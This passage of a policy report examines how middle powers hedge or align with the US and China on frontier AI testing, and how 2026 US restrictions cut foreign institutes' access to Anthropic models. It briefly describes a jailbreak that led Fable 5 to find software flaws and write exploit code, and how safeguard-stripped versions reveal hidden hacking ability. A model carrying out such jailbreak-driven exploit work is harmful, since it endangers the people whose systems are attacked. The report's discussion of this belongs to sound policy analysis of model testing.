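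The government chose to spend public money on the programme, which would leave the country with usable models if a foreign supplier withdrew. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, one of the best-known competitors, because the company's entry reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. That decision was stricter than security required, since China can't recall a downloaded component. It probably makes sense as industrial policy, because the programme is also meant to teach Korean companies to train models from scratch.

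However, the programme protects South Korea only partially, and more against losing access to a hosted model than against losing access to chips. Brookings notes that Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones, and their developers train them largely on American processors.

South Korea's diplomacy is hard to explain as delay. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration on the first day, in December 2025, and the San Francisco Declaration eleven months later. A government that wanted to keep both powers unsure of its position could have attended the first summit without signing, as the UAE and the Netherlands did. But Pax Silica is non-binding, as Tran's defenders could point out, so Seoul gave up few options by signing. The signature is therefore poor evidence for either view.

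A simpler explanation, from Brookings, is that Japan and South Korea align with Washington by default as long as middle powers have no framework of their own. On this account, Seoul delays over factories in China, where its companies have a lot to lose, and follows Washington elsewhere. Its testing policy fits this explanation, since it tests with American allies and nothing in its record in the Network suggests that it has kept a Chinese partner as an alternative.

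### India keeps its testing at home

India depends on the United States for advanced processors, cloud services and frontier models. Tran describes it as a leader in software services and engineering talent but not in hardware or frontier models. Its relations with China are more hostile than those of the other three countries. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash. Yet in January 2025 its technology minister said that India would host the open-weight models of the Chinese company DeepSeek on domestic servers, which would let it use Chinese models under its own control while still refusing Chinese services.

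The government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in the same month. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* places it in a second wave of such bodies, with those of Canada, Brazil and Israel. India designed it as a hub that works through universities and other research bodies. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that also funds computing power, Indian-language models, and domestic tools for auditing algorithms and detecting deepfakes.

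In 2023, before India had an AI safety institute, its telecommunications standards body published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. An evaluator assesses the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the chosen measures, and tests the system against them. The procedure resembles Singapore's approach to fairness, so a crosswalk between the two should be feasible. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 kept the voluntary approach, relied on existing laws instead of a new AI act, and gave the institute a role in research and testing.

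India has less influence over joint testing because it is outside the Network. In the third joint exercise, Singapore and Canada handled Hindi and Telugu, although nearly all of the several hundred million speakers of these languages live in India. The automated judges performed poorly in both languages, so an Indian institute could have made a useful contribution. It could also have objected if the translated tasks didn't reflect how people in India use such systems.

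Timing may explain India's absence from the Network better than non-alignment, the country's long-standing preference for staying out of other powers' alliances. The Network's founders built on the group that met in Seoul in 2024, before India had an institute. The Indian government has also signed two American declarations on AI supply chains and technology security, which are politically closer to an alliance than a group that compares benchmarks. India may also prefer a body that it helped to found.

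### What the AI Impact Summit settled on testing

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was India's best chance to shape global testing. It was the fourth in the series begun at Bletchley Park, and Tran expected it to strengthen India's role as a broker. As the summit approached, Leicht wrote in *What AI Summits Are For* that he expected no binding treaties or global safety standards. He thought the United States and China would fight off any outside attempt to steer their AI, and that the useful results would be trade deals and national plans.

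The outcome was close to what Leicht expected. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. It refers to a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that governments and developers can choose to use. The declaration sets no common test and does not require any country to accept another's results. In the same week, India joined Pax Silica, much the kind of practical deal Leicht had in mind.

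At the summit, several leading developers, some of them Indian, voluntarily committed to, among other things, better evaluate models in different languages and cultural settings. The joint tests showed the need for this, and it reflects India's priorities. But each company decides which languages to test and what to publish, so an Indian regulator may still be unable to compare two companies' scores in Hindi.

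Tran's account of "normative intermediation" fits this record only in part. The summits had already turned away from safety in Paris in February 2025, as Kore and Dhawan describe, so India did not start that shift. India can claim credit for a text that both powers endorsed and for company commitments that reflect its own priorities. Tran makes a larger claim about the G20 summit that India hosted in 2023, after which development-friendly language became part of AI negotiations. The paper doesn't show that India caused this, since many developing countries wanted the same language and might have obtained it under another host.

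India hedges against dependence on foreign suppliers in general. The government chose to pay for domestic models and for copies of foreign open-weight ones, which protect India against losing a supplier. Changing the language of a declaration doesn't amount to hedging, because India gave up little at the summit and gained no such protection. India doesn't use China as insurance against the United States, except in the limited sense that a downloaded Chinese model would still run if American ones became unavailable.

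### The United Arab Emirates aligns

The UAE once looked like a clear example of hedging. Its leading AI company, G42, worked with both American and Chinese partners, and Emirati mobile operators used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. That changed when the US government made Chinese ties an obstacle to getting advanced chips. By early 2024, G42 had said it would phase out Chinese hardware and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April.

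In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The campus includes the Stargate project's first site outside the United States. Chatham House treats this as alignment from a position of strength, because the UAE used its capital and energy to win access to advanced models and a place in the American data-centre system. It calls the country dependent but "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

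American officials still control how quickly the UAE gets advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 of up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, a fraction of what the full campus would need. Approving exports in instalments lets the United States keep its leverage after the UAE has built the power stations. The UAE's later proposal to track American chips and their users is consistent with that leverage, since it addresses American concern that chips could be diverted to China.

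The UAE's remaining ties with China are mostly outside frontier AI. China is a major trading partner, and both countries belong to the BRICS group of large emerging economies. Emirati researchers have also used Chinese models. In September 2025 a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they built on Alibaba's Qwen. Its successor, released in January 2026, used a base model that the university had trained itself.

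The UAE's central decision moved it away from hedging, as the test defines it. The UAE had a choice and made a sacrifice, but it gave up part of its fallback to get more from its main supplier. Chatham House describes alignment as a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. Two smaller policies move toward hedging. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has trained its own open-weight Falcon models for several years, which gives the UAE a real fallback. In 2025 the UAE also agreed to finance a large AI campus in France, which is a form of diversification, though the campus will probably run on American chips too.

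The whole strategy could be called another kind of hedge, because once American companies run important services from Abu Dhabi, Washington would hurt them by cutting the UAE off. Specialization can deter in this way, as ASML's position does for the Netherlands. But given time and money, Washington could build replacement data centres elsewhere more easily than anyone could replace ASML's machines.

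The UAE's testing capacity is harder to assess than its computing power. The country isn't in the Network, and Kore and Dhawan don't name it among those setting up safety institutes. Much of its visible work comes from developers. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute both signed the voluntary company commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, promising to assess severe risks and say at what point these would become intolerable. A company can test its own model well against its own thresholds, but a foreign government has no independent Emirati body to ask about the result.

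The UAE has the computing power and the researchers to test almost any open-weight model, but it seems to have put less effort into evaluating models than into hosting them. This gap is odd for a country that could afford a large institute, and it is risky. Chatham House advised aligned states to keep the skill to evaluate foreign systems and to agree in writing when a supplier may suspend access.

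### What might explain the differences

| State | Depends on the US for | Depends on China for | Testing body | Main methods | Does it hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Models, cloud, chips | Trade, some open-weight models | Leads joint tests in the Network | Its own, shared with the Network | Partly |
| South Korea | Defence, chip equipment, processors | Chip exports and factories | Member of the Network | The Network's, plus a national law | Yes, against loss of models |
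| India | Processors, cloud, models | Some open-weight models | Institute outside the Network | Domestic and voluntary | Yes, against foreign suppliers |
| UAE | Processors, models, export licences | Trade, telecoms equipment | No known equivalent | Mostly developers' own | Mostly no, it aligns |

Security alliances only partly explain the four countries' choices on AI testing and policy. South Korea is the only one with a US defense treaty, and it tests with other US allies. But Singapore, which has no such treaty, does more in the Network than South Korea. The UAE also has no such treaty, yet of the four it has tied its AI policy most closely to Washington.

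Market size doesn't explain these countries' choices any better. Under Drezner's theory, the largest market should write rules that others must follow. India has by far the largest population of the four but has chosen voluntary guidelines, while South Korea, with about 52 million people, has passed a binding law. India's size may have helped it bring both powers to New Delhi, but it hasn't given India a say in the Network's tests.

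Technical capacity fits the four cases best, if it means the capacity to test. Singapore invested early in testing software and a permanent team, and it leads in shared testing. South Korea has an institute that can run its own experiments. General strength in AI fits poorly, because the UAE trains models and owns a great deal of computing power but has little visible role in shared testing. The explanation is close to circular, though, since a state that wants a part in testing will build the capacity for it. Kenya also doesn't fit it well, because it joined the Network with far fewer resources than India or the UAE.

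A state's relations with China, which are not on this list, may matter as much and could explain whether it talks to Chinese regulators, whatever its alliances or skills. India has a disputed border with China and a history of bans, while Singapore has no territorial dispute with China and has the clearest Chinese channel on AI safety of the four. With four cases and at least four possible causes, almost any explanation can be made to fit.

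All four countries are well-known AI powers that signed both American declarations, so studying them can't show why some states refuse to sign. Indonesia would be a better comparison for Singapore. The two are neighbours in ASEAN, and both appear as hedgers in three or more of the accounts Haacke compared. But Indonesia joined WAICO on its first day and has stayed out of both Pax Silica and the Network.

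## When access to models was cut in 2026: what middle powers lost and how they responded

The US government twice restricted foreign access to new American models in 2026, and both times it relented within weeks. In June it barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. By late September it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. These episodes can serve as natural experiments on what happens to an ally's access when the US government becomes worried. Until then, the debate over whether aligning with the United States protects a middle power's access had been mostly theoretical.

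### How the US government gets its own access

CAISI, the American testing centre, gets models through agreements with the companies that build them. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

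The agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Developers also often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. In an invented example, a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but with its safeguards on, it solves only 5. A tester with only the public version reports 5% and can't tell which of the other 95 tasks the model was unable to do and which it refused. A tester with both versions also knows that the model could solve 60% if someone found a way around the safeguards.

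On 2 June President Trump added a second route through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order must not be read as creating a mandatory licence. Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme.

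The 30 days therefore come before trusted partners get access, which may itself be well before the public launch. If a developer finishes a model 44 days before launch and gives American agencies the full 30 days, a foreign institute that used to receive the model at once would have 14 days left, and only if it was on the list of partners. The order says early access for partners is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and a foreign testing body doesn't obviously fit that purpose.

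CAISI's role in the scheme was also uncertain. Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency, while CAISI's parent body is only consulted. They could not tell whether the new access would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run in parallel with them. A Financial Times report summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* suggested that CAISI and the NSA would both have a crucial role in setting standards.

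### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Before the launch, the British institute had joined the US government and several private organisations in trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

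The export-control directive arrived three days after the launch. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the Commerce Department had sent it. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees and, according to the company, gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

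Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed its grounds. When it repeated the exercise with less capable models, several found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the directive denied British and Japanese researchers an ability they could have got by downloading a Chinese model. However, Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. The result also concerns only one technique, so it does not show that Kimi K2.7 could do everything Mythos 5 could.

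Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone, including Americans. But nationality did affect the order in which access returned. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it was still working with the government on Mythos access for partners abroad.

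Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a small model that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming work. It promised to expand designated US government partners' early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's announcement contains no comparable promise to a foreign institute. American evaluators therefore ended up with better access than before, while everyone else at best regained what they had lost.

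### The British institute is left out

After June, the US government relied more on requests. It had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the White House called participation voluntary. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a transfer of power, because the companies had previously chosen their own partners.

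Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that similar American organisations did get access, and that the decision raised British fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports concern in both the British civil service and the institute. Anthropic gave no reason at the time. In the same month, it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5.

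A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported the White House request to OpenAI and Anthropic. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official as giving the reason "Because they're American companies" and adding that Washington followed the same policy for every new frontier model. The administration was weighing the cybersecurity risks of more capable models at the time, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

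The official's account of the policy is hard to reconcile with the British institute's testing of Fable 5's safeguards in June, before the model launched. The policy may have begun later than the official implied, or the institute may have been allowed to start once American agencies had finished. It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request, since the reports don't give the date of that request. Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have agreed. But Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to international partners, which suggests that the decision wasn't the company's alone.

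A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to the model. Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before the request became public. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that by October the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and for international regulation.

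On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give the institute early access without going against their own government. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, interprets this as a softer American stance on international AI safety, and notes that Trump's new AI task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents. It gives no official reason for the reversal and names no model that the institute later tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in mid-November, describe access as restored after 17 days, counting from Politico's report. The interruption lasted at least 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

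The British institute could still test Fable 5.1, the version on general release, from launch day. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. But the institute could not test in the weeks before launch, when a developer can most easily fix what testers find, and it could not test Mythos 5.1, the version that best shows what the model can do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute had found dozens of vulnerabilities in earlier pre-release tests, so the developers probably lost something too.

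### What can be inferred from two interruptions

| | June | September and October |
|---|---|---|
| American measure | Legally binding directive | Request to developers |
| Intended target | All foreign nationals | The British institute |
| What the target lost | Two released models | New models before release |
| Stated reason | National security | Securing American systems first |
| Duration | 19 days for Fable 5 | 17 days from the first report |

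Political alignment and competence were not enough for the UK to keep its access in September. The UK is a treaty ally, it signed Pax Silica on the first day, and Bloomberg describes its institute as the best-funded government AI body in the world.

Alignment may still make interruptions shorter or rarer. The UK regained access within weeks, and its standing in Washington may have helped. Testing this would require comparing the UK with a hedging state that had similar pre-release access and lost it at the same time. Singapore is the obvious candidate, but its agreement with Anthropic includes no priority access to unreleased models, so it had less to lose.

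The American motive also affects what other governments should expect. The stated reason is plausible, because a model good at finding software flaws endangers American networks until someone fixes those flaws, and every additional tester slightly raises the chance of a leak. Some British officials suspected protectionism. Under a pure security review, each model would become available once American agencies had finished with it. The administration instead appears to have withdrawn the request, which looks more like a change of policy than the end of a review, but it may have finished checking for the risks that worried it most. There is too little public evidence to settle this.

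The better a model is at hacking, the stronger the reason to restrict access to it, and the more a foreign government needs to know about it. Foreign testers are therefore likely to have the least reliable access to the models that most need testing, even when the security motive for restricting them is sincere.

Informal pressure may also be enough to cut off access, because a developer that depends on its government for contracts and export permissions has good reason to do what officials ask. Such a request is in some ways harder for a foreign government to deal with than an order, since there may be no published text to contest and no clear end date.

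Few governments seem to have distanced themselves from Washington in response. The ten partners that joined Pax Silica that month had probably decided to do so before the June directive. They may have been concerned about the cut-off, but not enough to back out.

### Chinese open-weight models need no permission

An institute in London or Nairobi can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking the developer or Beijing. It can remove the safeguards, repeat a test as often as its budget allows, and keep the copy. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the developer's agreement and, since 2026, in effect Washington's too. Middle powers can examine many Chinese models more thoroughly than they can examine the best models of their ally or main supplier.

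The advantage is limited. Testers usually get an open-weight model on the same day as everyone else, including criminals, and nobody can recall it if the tests go badly. A government that wants to influence a release therefore needs pre-release access to Chinese models as much as to American ones. The British institute also couldn't learn what Mythos 5.1 could do by studying Kimi K2.7, however thoroughly.

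Chinese models may not stay open either. According to July press reports cited by Graylin and colleagues, Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most advanced models but had not imposed them. If it did, institutes would keep the models they had already downloaded but could lose access to later ones. They would then depend on permission from both powers.

An institute could cheaply archive each important Chinese model release as a small hedge against Beijing cutting off access. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, and the institute could rent computing power only when it needed to run the model. Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models in reserve for a related purpose, so that public services have a fallback when a government restricts access to closed models.

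### Diplomacy and leverage

Most of the proposed responses come from think tanks, and the fairest way to judge them is by whether they would have changed what happened in June or September.

Two Chatham House papers from 2026 favour coordination among middle powers. In June, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* drew on earlier cyber crises to argue that these countries are stronger together. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* said that other middle powers increasingly recognised the need to cooperate, and urged the UK to help.

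The UK will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that the UK use the presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, and says it needs the support of both the United States and China to do so. Both countries are G20 members, as are the EU and ten of the eighteen middle powers in this report. The G20 also includes India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which do not belong to the Network.

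That condition is the plan's main weakness, because the G20 works by consensus and either power can block or weaken a text. Britain's aims are also still vague. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written exchange from November, the MP Victoria Collins asked whether the presidency would cover the security of AI models, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Foreign Office replied that AI would be "at the heart" of the presidency and promised details after the G20 summit in Miami, but did not commit itself on any of the three topics.

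Governments could, for example, promise to warn one another before they restrict a model and to exempt each other's official testers where they can. Such a promise might have helped the British institute in September, whereas a general declaration on guardrails would not have. The promise would be no more binding than the rest of a G20 text, but an American official would at least have had to explain why the UK didn't qualify.

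British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* puts bargaining power first. It argues that the UK should make its continued access serve the commercial and strategic interests of both Washington and the developers, and should prepare for losing that access. The proposed government taskforce was modelled on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The assets the paper lists include technical talent, safety expertise and influence among middle powers.

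This fits the earlier conclusion that a tester needs something its supplier can't easily do without. But the UK already had most of these assets in September and lost access anyway. The assets may have helped bring about the quick reversal, or the administration may have changed its mind for domestic reasons. Testing expertise also gives less leverage than a monopoly on chip-making machines, because American agencies and private companies can do some of the same work.

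### Pooling testing capacity

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others pool the parts of AI that need scale. They could share projects such as large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, while each country would control how it applies the results. The aim is to have enough alternatives that a country that loses one supplier doesn't have to give in to that supplier's government.

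The objection about cost is serious for the plan as a whole. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Testing would take only a small part of that, and pooling could make it cheaper. As an invented example, suppose each of the Network's nine members other than the United States spends 4 units testing the same open-weight model, for a total of 36. If one of them ran the test for 4 and the other eight each spent 0.5 checking its logs, the total would be 8. The saving depends on the other eight accepting the result, which no agreement yet obliges them to do.

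American retaliation is a bigger worry. According to Brookings, Washington could attach conditions to exports of advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships to discourage participation, or impose trade measures on semiconductors. The draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" suggests that some officials were already thinking along these lines. The coalition's own hardware would also leave it exposed. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings describes as a promising start, plans a computing cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, all subject to American jurisdiction.

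American companies also depend on European lithography machines and on Japanese and Korean materials and memory chips. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these supplies, because that would provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. It expects the mutual dependence to encourage restraint on both sides. Washington would have less reason to object to a shared testing programme that was publicly limited to open-weight models than to one that required access to closed models.

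Pooling wouldn't have restored Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, because nine testers can't examine a model that none of them can access. It could help when a company is merely reluctant to give access. If several governments agreed to buy only models that their joint testers had examined before release, a developer that refused would risk losing a large market. Brookings recommends joint procurement to give middle-power companies reliable customers, but the same purchasing power could be used to secure testing access. This would work much less well when Washington objects, because a developer can't sell a model that its government won't let it share.

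### A legal right to test

The British institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change that. The EU's AI Office already has a similar right for models on the European market.

A British law could have made a difference in September, because a legal duty in London would have given the developer a good excuse to turn down a request from Washington. Under the June directive, the same law would only have left Anthropic unable to comply with both governments, and the company would almost certainly have obeyed the one that regulates its exports. If the right covered only models on the British market, as the EU's does for Europe, it might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which initially went only to American organisations. A strict rule could also damage the goodwill on which the institute's access has rested so far.

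### A broker and an assurance industry

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on privileged access. They suggest that it act as an honest broker in technical research, because it has strong staff and is "not a product of either AI superpower". Possible subjects include ways to verify what an AI developer is doing and to identify and trace the actions of AI agents.

Much of this research doesn't require unreleased models, so it could have continued through both interruptions. The UK's claim to be an honest broker is less secure, because it has signed both Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration, and Beijing might reasonably see its institute as part of the American camp. The September request also showed that Washington can influence what the institute sees. The institute could still do useful work on verification methods that the US and China can each check for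 themselves, because neither would have to trust the British.

Their other proposal is for the institute to anchor a British assurance industry of private firms that test AI and certify the results. The institute would maintain Inspect, its testing software, and help set the requirements firms must meet to test AI for critical infrastructure. The industry already supports about 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government estimates it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. That much growth by then looks optimistic, particularly given that the government's innovation fund for the industry is £11 million.

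These firms mostly wouldn't need early access, since a bank that wants its chatbot tested is using a model already on sale, so the September request would barely have affected them. The June directive would have stopped all work on products built on Fable 5, but firms could have kept testing products that used other models. An assurance industry therefore does more to protect a country's ability to test ordinary uses of AI than its knowledge of the most dangerous models.

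Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge two drawbacks. First, the institute is a security research body, so ministers would have to widen its mandate. Second, technical staff are already its scarcest resource, and moving some of them from frontier testing to industry support would leave it with less to offer developers in return for access the next time the US government hesitates.

### Evaluators outside government

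Participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise broadly agreed that independent evaluators beyond the safety institutes are needed, as are more data on how AI systems behave in real use. They acknowledged structural and timing obstacles to collecting those data.

Private and academic evaluators would give middle powers another source of information. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic worked with several private organisations as well as the British and American governments. If one of those private organisations could publish its findings, a foreign ministry would learn something about the model even when its own institute had been denied access. An evaluator based in the United States might have kept working through the September episode, since the White House request concerned the British institute.

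The June directive would have applied to many of them, though, because it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. A research group in California with a Canadian and two Indian engineers would have had to take all three off the work. Independent evaluators also usually depend on the developer for access, may depend on it for payment, and can lose both if they publish something damaging. Some of what they find about hacking or biological weapons will be too dangerous to publish.

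Governments could reduce that dependence by funding evaluators themselves, and a group of middle powers could share the cost. They could also fund evaluators in several countries, so that no single government's order would stop all the work. But a ministry in Seoul or New Delhi that received a report from a private laboratory in California would have to decide whether to act on a test that its own staff couldn't repeat.
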